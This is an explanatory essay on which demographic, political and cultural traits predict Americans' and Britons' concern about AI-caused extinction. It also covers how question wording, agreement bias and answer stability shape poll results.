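# Political identity, cultural worldview and other survey predictors of views on AI risk

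## The two camps and what an identity explanation claims

For about a decade, pollsters and academic researchers have asked people whether artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity or permanently escape human control. They usually also record respondents' sex, age, income, party and religion, and sometimes their personality, so anyone with the data can see which traits go with worry and which with indifference. Researchers call a trait a predictor if it is statistically associated with an answer, whether or not it causes the answer.

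AI catastrophe means human extinction or a lasting loss of human control caused by AI. The term doesn't cover lost jobs, cheating at school or fake news. General AI attitude is a separate term for whether a person expects AI as a whole to turn out good or bad. Liking or disliking AI doesn't determine how likely a person thinks extinction is. For example, someone who enjoys using a chatbot all day may still put the chance at one in ten.

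The concerned think AI catastrophe is a serious possibility. One of them, Paul Christiano, left the AI company OpenAI in 2021 to found a safety nonprofit. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as now seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term." The dismissive think AI catastrophe is too unlikely to matter. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that AI already does harm and that machines will presumably outthink people some day, but writes that he has never seen a sophisticated account of how such a machine would get from a motive to the annihilation of the species. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, went further in a 2023 essay for the firm's site, writing that AI has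 no goals and is "not going to come alive any more than your toaster will."

Both camps have arguments, and each thinks the other is unpersuaded because of who its members are. This is an identity explanation, the claim that people hold a belief because it fits the group they belong to and not because of evidence.

### How each camp explains the other

In his essay, Andreessen gives three such explanations for why people are concerned about AI. He says engineers who warn about their own inventions are boasting, because confessing to a terrible power is a way to claim it. He says professional "AI safety experts" are paid to be alarmed. He describes the rest as members of a millenarian cult, a familiar type in the West, who expect an upheaval to end the present order and bring in a purified one.

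Writers on the left have reached conclusions similar to Andreessen's. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), reads insiders' extinction warnings as claims that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. The scholar Kate Crawford linked the fear to social position in The New York Times' *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem* (2016, reprinted in part by Boing Boing). She described the loudest voices on superintelligence (AI far smarter than people) as "affluent white men" for whom, perhaps, an artificial apex predator is the biggest threat left. Others compare these beliefs to religion. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, calls the industry's faith in superintelligence cult-like, and an essayist for the Social Science Research Council compares AI doom with religious apocalypse stage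 by stage, from the prophecy through the tribulation to the saving intervention.

Some people concerned about AI risk also explain their opponents' views by factors other than evidence. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Roman Yampolskiy (2021) argues that AI researchers and executives might doubt the danger because their careers, reputations and stock options depend on unobstructed development. He quotes Upton Sinclair's remark that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it, and compares the industry with tobacco companies that vouched for cigarettes. He also suggests that some people will reject the idea of a machine that outperforms them, even if it is true, because it threatens their sense of worth. Yet he calls the doubters smart and ethical, and accepts that the evidence about future systems is weaker than the evidence about present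 ones. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) describes the public debate as turning tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" used as insults.

None of this would refute anybody, since a belief can have a disreputable origin and still be true. Andreessen himself writes that impugning motives is not enough and that the arguments need judging on their merits, though he then impugns the motives. Matthew Adelstein, a student in the other camp who writes about these questions, made the same point. He is quoted in Roytburg (2025), *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, as saying that the agreement of some wealthy people about a risk "isn't an argument against it." Still, an identity explanation is a factual claim about why people believe things, and it may be right or wrong.

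An identity explanation is hard to test on individuals. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) disputes the theory that warnings about AI risk are a sales pitch. He points out that in October 2013 Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was already discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity, though he had no job in the technology industry. That is good evidence against money as the cause, but it doesn't count against the influence of a subculture, because Amodei was debating with Eliezer Yudkowsky and other AI safety enthusiasts, who make up that subculture. Alexander also mentions that the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who is not worried about the risk, runs a $3 billion AI company. LeCun voiced his doubts for years before he had that company, though he was then working for Meta, which also builds AI.

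### What each explanation predicts

A more serious problem is that a loose identity explanation fits any outcome. Yampolskiy expects an industry with money at stake to deny the danger, as tobacco companies did. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, starts from the same tobacco companies and profit motive but concludes that the AI industry heavily publicizes future risks. If financial interest can explain denying the danger and proclaiming it equally well, it doesn't explain either one until someone specifies which it predicts.

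Surveys can test these explanations. If people worry about AI risk because they belong to a wealthy, educated, male, technical subculture or have an apocalyptic temperament, concern should rise with those traits. If people dismiss the risk because they gain from the technology, feel safe in the present order or follow a party, dismissal should be more common among men and rise with income, AI use and party loyalty.

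| Trait | If identity explains concern | If identity explains dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Male sex | Men are more concerned | Men are more dismissive |
| Higher income | Richer people are more concerned | Richer people are more dismissive |
| More education | Graduates are more concerned | No clear prediction |
| Technical work, use of AI | Technical people are more concerned | Heavy users are more dismissive |
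| Apocalyptic temperament | Those who have it are more concerned | No clear prediction |
| Party loyalty | No clear prediction | Followers of a dismissive party are more dismissive |

The two explanations make opposite predictions on sex and income, so the same survey question can count against one and support the other. The prediction about men in the right-hand column has a long history in research on other hazards. Psychologists call the pattern the white male effect: white men on average rate many risks lower than other people do. The party prediction depends on a party cue, a signal from leaders about which view their side holds. President Trump gave such a cue in September 2026, when he called fears of humanity's imminent extinction a "hoax" (Geo News, *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'*, 2026).

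The left-hand column needs a caveat, because Crawford wrote about the loudest voices. A few thousand vocal people can be rich, male and technical even if the millions who quietly share their worry are not. A poll of the public can therefore refute the claim that concern in general is an elite view, but testing the claim about activists requires a survey of activists.

It also matters which belief the explanation is about. While advising Trump on AI, David Sacks blamed American distrust of the technology on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by rich donors. Many of the donors belong to effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use data and reason to do the most good. As evidence, Sacks cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China but 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. That question measures general attitudes toward AI. Adelstein objected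 that most people fear cheating, bias and job loss, not the catastrophe the donors warn about. The two countries also differ in so many ways that the gap could have almost any cause.

A rival to both identity explanations is that people adjust their views in response to information and experience, such as what they read, the news they watch and the AI products they try. If this mainly explains their views, those views should differ with what people know and have seen. When the news changes, views should shift in every group at about the same time, leaving only modest gaps between groups. This explanation leaves open whether knowing more makes people more or less worried. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of the survey literature, report that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic but can be more worried about certain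 risks.

The rival account shares some predictors with the other two. If heavy users of AI are less worried, that could be because they profit from it or because daily use has shown them how it fails. A degree can indicate that someone belongs to an elite or that they are well read. More than one account can also hold at once, as in what the legal scholar Dan Kahan calls identity-protective cognition, where people take in the evidence but interpret it in whichever way keeps them in good standing with their group.

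### The symmetry rule

Each camp tends to attribute its own view to reasoning or knowledge and the other's to self-interest or group loyalty. People concerned about AI risk say that they have followed the argument and that those who dismiss it have a financial stake in AI. Those who dismiss the risk cite their knowledge of how software works and say the concerned have joined a cult. Historians of science used to write similarly, attributing an astronomer's correct view to observation and a mistaken one to fear of the Church.

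The sociologist David Bloor objected to this in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976). He proposed four tenets for the sociology of knowledge, quoted in the lecture notes for *SOCI 325*, a course in the sociology of science. The study of belief should be causal, looking for the conditions that bring a belief about. It should be impartial, explaining both true and false beliefs, and both rational and irrational ones. It should be symmetrical: "The same types of cause would explain, say, true and false beliefs." And it should be reflexive, meaning its explanations must apply to sociology too.

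The symmetry tenet allows evidence to be a real cause of belief, though people sometimes take it to mean that only social causes are real. One could follow it by explaining every belief through evidence, and Bloor wrote that causes other than social ones would play their part. Some philosophers make a better objection, that a belief someone reaches by checking the evidence and a belief someone picks up at the dinner table seem to have different kinds of cause. A rule that treats the two alike loses the distinction one wanted to draw.

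That objection does not refute a weaker rule, which is enough for comparing two camps. A researcher must look for the same kinds of cause in the concerned and the dismissive, using the same measure and standard of proof, though the results may differ. Applying this rule to party adds an entry to the table. If Republicans become more dismissive because their president is, Democrats might become more concerned because he is dismissive, so a researcher needs to check both parties.

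### Reading the numbers

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two things follow a straight-line relationship. At 0, a straight line doesn't help predict one from the other, while at 1 or −1 it predicts exactly. The square of the correlation is the variance explained, or R², which is the share of the variation in people's answers that a predictor accounts for. With several predictors, R² is the share they account for together.

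Take an invented survey of two equally large groups. In one, 70% are worried about AI catastrophe; in the other, 50%. Score each worried person 1 and everyone else 0. The average over the whole sample is 0.6. The variance is the average squared distance from that figure:

0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

Now replace each person's answer with the average of his or her group, either 0.7 or 0.5. Everyone then sits 0.1 from the overall average, and the variance of these group averages is 0.1² = 0.01. The group accounts for 0.01 out of 0.24, or about 4% of the variance. (The correlation is the square root, about 0.2.)

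If 70% of one group and 50% of another equally large group are worried, the twenty-point gap is newsworthy, but 96% of the variance lies within the groups. Knowing a person's group doesn't even help in guessing whether they are worried. Without it, the best strategy is to guess "worried" every time, which is right 60% of the time, and with it the best guesses are still right 60% of the time. If the groups split 90 to 10 instead, R² would be 64%, which is closer to what people imagine when they call a belief tribal.

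Identity can still matter when R² is low, because careless answers add variation that no predictor can explain, and a respondent's sex is a poor measure of whether they belong to a Californian subculture. A small effect can also be "statistically significant", which means only that chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large. With 5,000 people in each group, a gap of 51.5% to 48.5% easily passes the usual test, yet group membership explains less than 0.1% of the variance.

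Traits are also often correlated with each other, so researchers use regression. They enter several predictors together and estimate a regression coefficient for each, which is how much the answer differs with that trait when the other measured traits, called controls, stay fixed. Suppose 40% of AI users and 60% of non-users are worried, regardless of sex, and that 70% of men and 30% of women use AI. Then 46% of men and 54% of women are worried. A regression that includes both sex and use gives a coefficient of 20 points for use and zero for sex.

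Sex may still matter. Perhaps men take up AI because of how their friends and workplaces treat it. If so, group membership affects views through AI use, and holding use fixed hides that effect. The raw gap and the controlled gap measure different things, so both are useful.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public about whether AI could come to have experiences, applies the method to a related question. Its analysis entered age, gender, religiosity, left-right politics and frequency of AI use together. Among the researchers, only frequency of use was associated with the forecasts, with heavier users expecting such systems sooner. Among the public, no demographic or psychological trait predicted the forecasts. The analysis did not adjust for the number of tests. At the usual threshold, about one test in twenty comes up significant when there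 is no real effect, so a lone significant coefficient warrants some caution.

All of this presupposes a decent sample. In a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from the population, so that the sample resembles the population within a margin they can calculate. A volunteer sample consists of people who chose to take part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a very clear example, reports a poll of 89 people at a public lecture at Harvard. The median attendee already put the risk at 40–60% before the talk, and at 60–80% afterwards. The poll is some evidence of how a sympathetic audience's views change, but it is almost no evidence of how worried the public is.

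Self-selection can also distort comparisons between groups. The 25 attendees from academia and the 64 from outside it did not differ significantly on any measure, but everyone in the room had chosen to spend time on the subject, so people who thought it silly were missing from both groups. Many AI polls use volunteers from online panels and weight them to match the census. Weighting can correct the mix of ages and sexes, but it can't do much about a panel whose members all spend their spare time online, which could skew their answers about AI.

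## How concern about AI catastrophe is measured

Two American polls published two weeks apart in September 2026 found that 63% and 73% of adults appeared concerned about AI catastrophe. In April 2023, polls that approached the subject in other ways produced figures from 4% to 46%. Some of the rise is real, because AI became much more capable and prominent in between. But the 2023 figures, all from the same month, differ by a factor of more than ten, mostly because the polls asked different questions.

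The higher of the two recent figures, 73%, comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30. The poll asked adults how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival." The 73% combines the 38% who were very concerned and the 35% who were somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all. Quinnipiac generally has interviewers call random phone numbers, sometimes adding text messages that lead to a web survey, according to its *Participant Privacy Notice*. This makes its samples closer to probability samples than those of most polls on this subject.

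The London firm Public First conducted the other poll for the news outlet Politico, questioning 2,064 adults online on September 13–15. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Politico added these together and described the 63% as seeing "a real possibility," as quoted in Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026).

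Both headline figures depend on which answers count as concern. Quinnipiac's falls to 38% if only the "very concerned" are included, and Politico's falls to 37% if "moderate risk" is excluded. The near match may be a coincidence, since a "moderate risk" of the end of humanity could mean one chance in three to one person and one in a hundred to another.

### Lists, blank lines and percentages

The polling company YouGov instead lets people pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial intelligence…* (2023) reports that 17% of Britons picked robots or AI in 2023, up from 5% in 2016 and 7% in February 2022. In the American version, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 16% of the 1,128 citizens surveyed on August 14–16, 2025, picked AI, well behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic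 (26%) and an asteroid (22%).

About seven weeks earlier, YouGov (2025) asked 1,112 citizens from the same volunteer panel how concerned they were about AI causing the end of the human race, and 43% said they were very or somewhat concerned.

Both figures can be right without anyone having changed their mind, because the list measures how respondents rank the threats. Someone who gives AI a one-in-ten chance of ending humanity will leave it out if nuclear war, climate change and disease all seem more likely to do so, and someone who thinks extinction is practically impossible may still tick AI as the least unlikely cause.

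The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns for awareness of existential risks, uses an open-ended question. It recruits 300 American adults through the paid-survey site Prolific and asks them to write down three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, starting with the most probable. "Robots" and "computers" count as mentions of AI, but "technology" doesn't. The share mentioning AI rose from 7% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026.

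The Observatory warns that some participants don't take every question seriously, and it doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful by itself. The trend is more reliable, because with samples of 300, chance alone would produce a ten-point rise less than 1% of the time, assuming the kind of people who sign up to Prolific hasn't changed.

In summer 2024, the research group Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults the blank-line question and compared the results with those from YouGov's list. On the blank lines, 9% named AI, while 17% chose it from the list. Climate change showed the opposite pattern, with 58% on the blank lines and 38% on the list. Nearly all of Rethink Priorities' respondents gave three answers, while YouGov's seem to have picked about two each. That difference should raise every blank-line figure, yet AI's was still lower. Either people don't think of AI until they see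 it listed, or they think of it but fear looking silly. Asking about concern again gives a far higher figure, with 75% of Britons telling YouGov in December 2025 that they were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity.

Limited answer space can also distort comparisons between groups. Supporters of the right-wing party Reform UK rarely named climate change and tended to be the most likely to name AI. Rethink Priorities suspects this may be because leaving out climate change gave them room for another answer.

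None of these formats shows how likely people think extinction is. To measure that, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,407 American adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The poll ran on Prolific on June 2–3, 2023, and the researchers statistically adjusted the results to match the population. The most common answer was around 1%, and 13% of people gave exactly zero. The median was about 15%, and a long tail of high answers raised the average to 26%. Readers could therefore get very different impressions depending on which figure they see. Rethink Priorities recommends showing the whole distribution, and warns that people may not fully understand the probabilities they give. Some respondents, for instance, write 50% to mean that they have no idea.

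Answers also differ when the scale uses words instead of numbers. Two months earlier, Rethink Priorities had found that 66% of respondents called extinction from AI "not at all likely" over a shorter period than the one to 2100. The longer period must explain some of the fall from 66% to 13%, but presumably many people who would write 1% choose "not at all likely" when the only options are words.

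The cleanest comparison is from April 2023, when three organizations polled Americans about AI catastrophe. YouGov surveyed 1,000 adult citizens, Rethink Priorities (2023) surveyed 2,444 adults, and the Observatory surveyed its usual sample of 300. All three used online volunteers.

| What Americans answered in April 2023 | Pollster | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov | 46% |
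| AI at least somewhat likely to end it, with no time limit | YouGov | 44% |
| Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years | Rethink Priorities | 22% |
| AI among the three likeliest causes within 100 years, in their own words | Existential Risk Observatory | 12% |
| Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years | Rethink Priorities | 9% |
| AI the single likeliest cause, from a short list | Rethink Priorities | 4% |

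Small changes of wording within one format seem to matter much less. Earlier that month YouGov had put the concern question to 20,810 adults, straight after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity." After criticism on social media, it revised the survey to ask first about extinction in general, list AI with eight other causes, move the question about risks to the end, and skip the concern question for anyone who thought AI could not cause extinction. The result was 46% both times, so the charge that a loaded lead-in produced the worry doesn't hold up, at least for the concern question. YouGov also tried three wordings of a question about pausing AI development, each on a random third of the sample, and support stayed between 57% and 61%.

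### What a concern scale mixes together

Rethink Priorities pointed out in April 2023 that people can understand a question about concern in several ways. They may report how probable an event seems, how bad it would be, how anxious they feel about it, or some blend of these.

Blending likelihood and severity in one question matters a great deal for extinction because the outcome is so severe. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts, on average, to 80 million deaths. Someone who reasons this way can be "very concerned" while thinking that humanity will almost certainly be fine. Another person may give the same 1% and be unconcerned, as people are about most things that are 99% likely not to happen. The two would land at opposite ends of Quinnipiac's scale even though they agree about AI. They might also belong to opposite camps, since people differ on how small a risk has to be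 before it stops mattering.

People's concern about a threat can differ from how likely they think it is. When YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction in April 2023, 62% of respondents thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it, perhaps because some of those who expect it also expect to be saved. For AI, 44% thought extinction was at least somewhat likely and 46% were concerned, though these were not necessarily the same people.

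People who are concerned about human survival can also have different causes in mind. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% said they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. The 73% therefore includes many people who mainly fear human misuse of AI, and a question that excluded misuse would probably produce a lower figure.

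People can express concern about AI on a survey scale without worrying about it much in daily life. In the April 2023 Rethink Priorities poll, 72% said they worried little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects. The opinion magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought human extinction from AI likely, while 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues. "Don't care" is a harsh reading, because voters could list only two issues, and some may think that no politician can do anything about extinction or that it is centuries away.

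### Agreeing, and answering off the cuff

Another explanation for Jain's result is that many of the 27% had never considered the question and gave an answer to be helpful. Rethink Priorities calls such answers "pseudo-opinions," and questions about extinction by AI are likely to elicit them. In an August 2025 YouGov poll, 40% of Americans said they understood the issues around AI not very much or not at all.

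People who have no settled view tend to base their answers on whatever comes to mind, such as their general feeling about AI, a film, or the previous question. In its April 2023 poll, YouGov asked about the end of the human race before naming any causes, and 43% were concerned. When it then asked about nuclear weapons causing it, 66% were concerned. At least 23% of the sample must therefore have reported concern about extinction by nuclear weapons but not about extinction in general. YouGov's explanation is that naming a specific cause makes the danger easier to picture. Concern was also higher when the named cause was AI, but only slightly, at 46%.

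Agreement bias, the tendency of some respondents to say yes to any statement, is a more predictable distortion. In a June 2023 Rethink Priorities poll, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed with a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority." The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had issued the statement, and prominent AI researchers and executives had signed it. In the same sample, the typical respondent put the risk at 15%, and 68% worried about AI a little or not at all. These answers are consistent, because even a chance of extinction far below 15% would justify making it a priority. But they don't show how many of the 59% agreed out of conviction.

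Researchers can measure agreement bias by giving half of the sample the opposite statement. Suppose opinion is evenly divided, but 20% of people agree with any statement. Then 60% of those given the original statement will agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority, made up of the 20% who always agree and half of the other 80%. Likewise, 60% of those given the opposite statement will agree that it should not be a priority. The two shares add up to 120%, and the 20 points above 100% are the bias. Rethink Priorities varied the order of its answer options and asked about support for the statement (58% supported it) as well as agreement with it, but neither step detects people who agree with everything.

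Agreement bias can make a trait seem to predict concern about AI when it doesn't, whereas random noise only makes predictors look weaker. People who tend to agree with survey statements will seem concerned if the statement is that AI may destroy humanity, and dismissive if it is that such fears are exaggerated. Any trait correlated with this tendency will then seem to predict whichever view the statement expresses. Someone who wanted to show that either side is credulous could do so by choosing the wording.

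### How much of an answer lasts

If many answers are improvised, the same people should give different ones when asked again a few months later. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides data to check this for general attitudes toward AI. The center, at the University of Pennsylvania, interviewed 1,330 adults from a probability-based panel between February 17 and March 20, 2026, and reinterviewed 1,241 of them between June 16 and July 19. Both times, respondents rated AI's likely impact on the United States over the next ten years on a five-step scale from very positive to very negative.

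The share of the public expecting a negative impact hardly changed, from 41.9% in the spring to 39.5% in the summer, which is well within the margin of error. Individuals' answers changed more, with a correlation of 0.64 between the first and second answers among the 1,089 people in the comparison. The correlation was 0.66 for how often people had used AI in the past month and 0.55 for whether they wanted new data centers nearby.

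Squaring 0.64 gives 0.41, so a person's own answer in the spring explains about 41% of the variance in the summer answers. That isn't yet the most that any predictor could explain, because the spring answer contains errors of its own. Suppose each answer consists of a settled view, the same both times, plus noise that is fresh each time, such as a misread option or a coin toss between "equal" and "somewhat negative." The two answers can then resemble each other only through the settled view, and the correlation equals its share of the variance:

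variance of settled views ÷ variance of answers = 0.64

A predictor that captured the settled view perfectly would explain 64% of the variance in the answers, the most any predictor could explain. The highest possible correlation with the answers is therefore 0.8, the square root of 0.64.

Some people really did change their minds between the interviews, and a single correlation can't separate them from people who answered carelessly. Perhaps people's actual views account for 80% of the variance in answers at any one time, and their views in the spring correlate at 0.8 with their views in the summer. The answers would then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, exactly as observed, and something that shifts along with people's views, like the news they saw that week, could explain up to 80% of the variance. Annenberg has done only two interviews so far, and a third would help distinguish real change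 from noise. If views were changing this way, the first and third answers would correlate at only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51, because real change accumulates, whereas under pure noise the correlation would stay at 0.64.

The 64% ceiling is safer for traits that don't change in four months, such as sex. A fixed trait with a constant effect pushes both answers in the same direction, so it shouldn't explain more of the variation than the two answers share. The ceiling could also be too high, because people who always tick the middle option, or who remember their last answer, add to the correlation even if they have no view of AI.

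Noise therefore does little to explain why a predictor of general AI attitude is weak. A gap of 70% to 50% between two groups explains 4% of the variance, and dividing by 0.64 to allow for noise raises this to only about 6%. Answers about extinction, which Annenberg did not ask about, may well be noisier. If settled views made up only 30% of the variance in those answers, the same 4% would be about 13% of the variance in settled views, which is still small.

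### Which outcome was measured?

Annenberg's question about general attitudes toward AI is typical, since these are easier to ask about than extinction. The factors that predict general attitudes may not predict concern about extinction, though the two sometimes move together. In YouGov's polls, the share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race rose from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025, and the share expecting AI to have negative effects on society rose from 40% to 47%.

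But many people hold one view without the other. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% of adults were concerned about human survival and 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, so at least 20% were concerned about survival but didn't expect more harm than good in their own lives. Rethink Priorities found in April 2023 that people's day-to-day worry about AI depended more on whether they expected general harm from it than on whether they expected extinction. So even in a survey about extinction, a question about worry partly measures general attitudes toward AI.

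A predictor's relationship to views on AI can also depend on the question. In YouGov's August 2025 survey, men were about twice as likely as women to feel positive about AI, but almost equal shares of each picked it as a likely cause of extinction. For AI use, the direction of the relationship seems to have changed with the question. Frequent users were more concerned about extinction than non-users in YouGov's April 2023 poll, while weekly users were more optimistic than other people about AI's effect on society in the June 2025 poll. Neither example is conclusive, because choosing three causes from a list is a crude measure of concern and the two polls on AI use were two years apart.

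A trait's correlation with dismissing extinction risk from AI can't be reliably inferred from its correlation with liking AI. Suppose a trait correlates at 0.2 with liking AI, and liking AI correlates at 0.5 with dismissing extinction risk. The trait's correlation with dismissing the risk could then be anywhere between about −0.75 and 0.95. Multiplying the two figures, which gives 0.1, is right only if the trait has no other connection with dismissal.

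Whether a trait predicts concern or dismissiveness depends on which outcome the researchers measured. Questions about how likely an AI catastrophe is, answered in words or percentages, come closest to the belief that divides the concerned from the dismissive. Concern scales also measure how bad people think a catastrophe would be and how anxious they feel about it. Lists of dangers show how AI ranks against other threats, and open-ended questions show whether it comes to mind at all. If graduates name AI more often in response to an open-ended question, they may just have heard more about it. Similarly, if men like AI more than women do, that does not show that they are more dismissive of extinction risk.

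## Gender, age, race, education and income

Surveys regularly find that women view AI less favorably than men do, but they find no consistent gender gap on questions about AI catastrophe. In 2023, older Americans were warier of AI than younger ones but less likely to think it could end humanity. Few surveys ask the same people about both general wariness of AI and catastrophic risk.

### Sixteen worries and twelve traits

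The website Clearer Thinking surveyed 403 American adults in October 2025. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes the results. Participants rated sixteen concerns about AI, shown in random order, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control worried people most, followed by job loss, concentration of power, autonomous weapons, people ceding more and more control to AIs, ideological bias, plagiarism, discrimination, inequality, people who secretly use AI, superintelligence, low-quality content, and relationships with AIs. The possible suffering of AIs came last and was the only concern with an average below 2 ("somewhat concerned").

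People who worried about one item tended to worry about the others. The average correlation between two items was 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about half the variance in the answers. Travis M. therefore averaged each person's sixteen ratings into one score for overall concern. The median score was 2.63.

He then entered twelve traits into a regression: age, gender, education, self-rated knowledge of AI, three measures of conservatism (general, fiscal and social), social class, household income, how urban the person's area was, religiosity and spirituality. Only two had a significant effect of any size. Women scored 0.25 points higher than otherwise similar men, and spirituality had a coefficient of 0.12. All twelve traits together explained 8% of the variance. Twelve meaningless predictors would explain about 3% by chance in a sample of this size, so the corrected figure is nearer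 5%.

The study's items relevant to AI catastrophe are superintelligence, defined as an AI that far surpasses humans and gains the power to shape civilization, and ceding control. Concern about superintelligence correlated only with spirituality (0.20). Concern about ceding control, which ranked seventh, correlated with no trait. Travis M. explains in *What's scaring people about AI?*, a shorter version of the study, that if no trait is listed under a concern, the study found none that correlated with it.

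"None" means no correlation above 0.15. If answers about superintelligence have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, which is ordinary for a five-step scale, a correlation of 0.15 with sex would mean a gap of about 0.4 points between men and women. That is more than the 0.25 that the regression found for overall concern. The study can therefore rule out a large demographic divide over superintelligence, but not a modest one. The participants were volunteers from Clearer Thinking's own recruitment platform, three-quarters of them claimed at least moderate knowledge of AI, and race was not among the twelve traits.

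### Gender

The gender gap in general attitudes toward AI predates ChatGPT. In 2019 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published a survey of Americans for the research group GovAI. The chapter *General attitudes toward AI* reports that 41% of adults supported developing AI but only 35% of women did, which implies about 47% of men did. Being male still predicted support in a regression that included the other demographic traits. The chapter also cites a 2017 survey in the European Union in which 54% of women and 67% of men viewed AI positively.

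The gender gap has persisted even as AI has changed greatly. In the regressions on American data in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), being a woman was the only trait consistently associated with concern about AI, opposition to its development, a belief that its risks outweigh its benefits, and a negative outlook. Pew Research Center's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* (2026) found that in February 2026 women were still more negative than men about AI's effects over the next 20 years.

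In late 2023, Beatrice Magistro, R. Michael Alvarez and their colleagues asked about 3,000 people in the United States and Canada to weigh AI's risks against its benefits on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher numbers meant greater risks. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, ScienceBlog reports. The gender gap was therefore about half a point, and both averages were near the middle of the scale.

The researchers offer two explanations, which Caltech, Alvarez's university, summarizes as risk orientation and exposure. Women chose guaranteed money over a gamble with a larger prize more often than men did. Women and men also tend to hold different jobs, which AI may affect differently. Northeastern University (2026) reports that women were more skeptical of AI at work only when its economic outcome was uncertain.

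Aversion to gambles doesn't fully explain the gender gap in views on AI risk. If it did, women should stand out most on extinction, the worst gamble, but nearly equal shares of men and women picked AI as a likely cause of extinction in the YouGov poll of August 2025. Similarly, *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) reports that women were 57% of the people who named the erosion of creativity as a risk of AI and 54% of those who named job losses, but 50.5% of the 1,400 who named the loss of human agency, about what one would expect if sex made no difference.

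In an April 2023 Rethink Priorities poll, women were more doubtful than men that AI will ever become more intelligent than people. Yet women were more supportive of a pause in AI research, which men opposed about one and a half times as often. This suggests that answers to questions about the likelihood of catastrophe reflect women's greater doubt about AI's capabilities, while answers to questions about policy or general attitude reflect their greater desire for caution.

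### The white male effect

Men's greater ease with AI looks like a pattern psychologists had already found with other hazards. In 1994 James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz published a national American survey of how people rated environmental health risks. White women rated the risks much higher than white men did, while nonwhite men and women gave similar ratings. White men differed from everyone else, mostly because about 30% of them gave extremely low ratings. That subgroup was better educated, richer and more conservative than average.

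That pattern is hard to explain by biology alone, since biological differences would presumably produce a gap between nonwhite men and nonwhite women too. Flynn and his colleagues suggested that white men worry less because they have more power and status, do more to create and manage hazardous technologies, gain more from them, and have more reason to trust the people in charge. Dan Kahan and others later proposed identity-protective cognition instead. On that account, the men who are unworried are those whose standing depends on activities that critics call dangerous, and they defend those activities to protect their standing.

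Views on AI risk show the white male effect only if men are less worried than women and white men account for the difference, with nonwhite men answering much as women do.

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) provides the best data on both. It analyzes the answers of 5,255 adults from a probability sample that Pew surveyed in August 2024. Nine questions covered bias, impersonation, privacy, inaccuracy, human connection, job loss, excitement, trust and regulation, but none covered catastrophe. The paper sorts people into four groups by the pattern of their answers: 29% were extremely alarmed, 43% very concerned, 17.5% moderately skeptical, and nearly 11% mostly unworried.

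With other traits held fixed, a man's odds of being in the unworried group rather than the largest one were 1.96 times a woman's. The unworried are about a tenth of adults, so roughly one man in seven and one woman in fourteen are in that group. Men and women hardly differed at the alarmed end, where the odds ratio was 0.90, within the range that chance could produce. The gender gap on AI therefore comes largely from a minority of very relaxed men, as Flynn and his colleagues found with other hazards.

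Every other racial group had higher odds than white people of being unworried, the opposite of what the white male effect would predict. The odds were 1.28 times as high for Black adults, 1.42 for Asian adults, 1.64 for Hispanic adults and 2.62 for people of other races, though the differences for Black and Asian adults could be chance. Black adults were also more likely than white adults to be extremely alarmed, by a factor of 1.40, so if anything they were spread toward both ends of the range.

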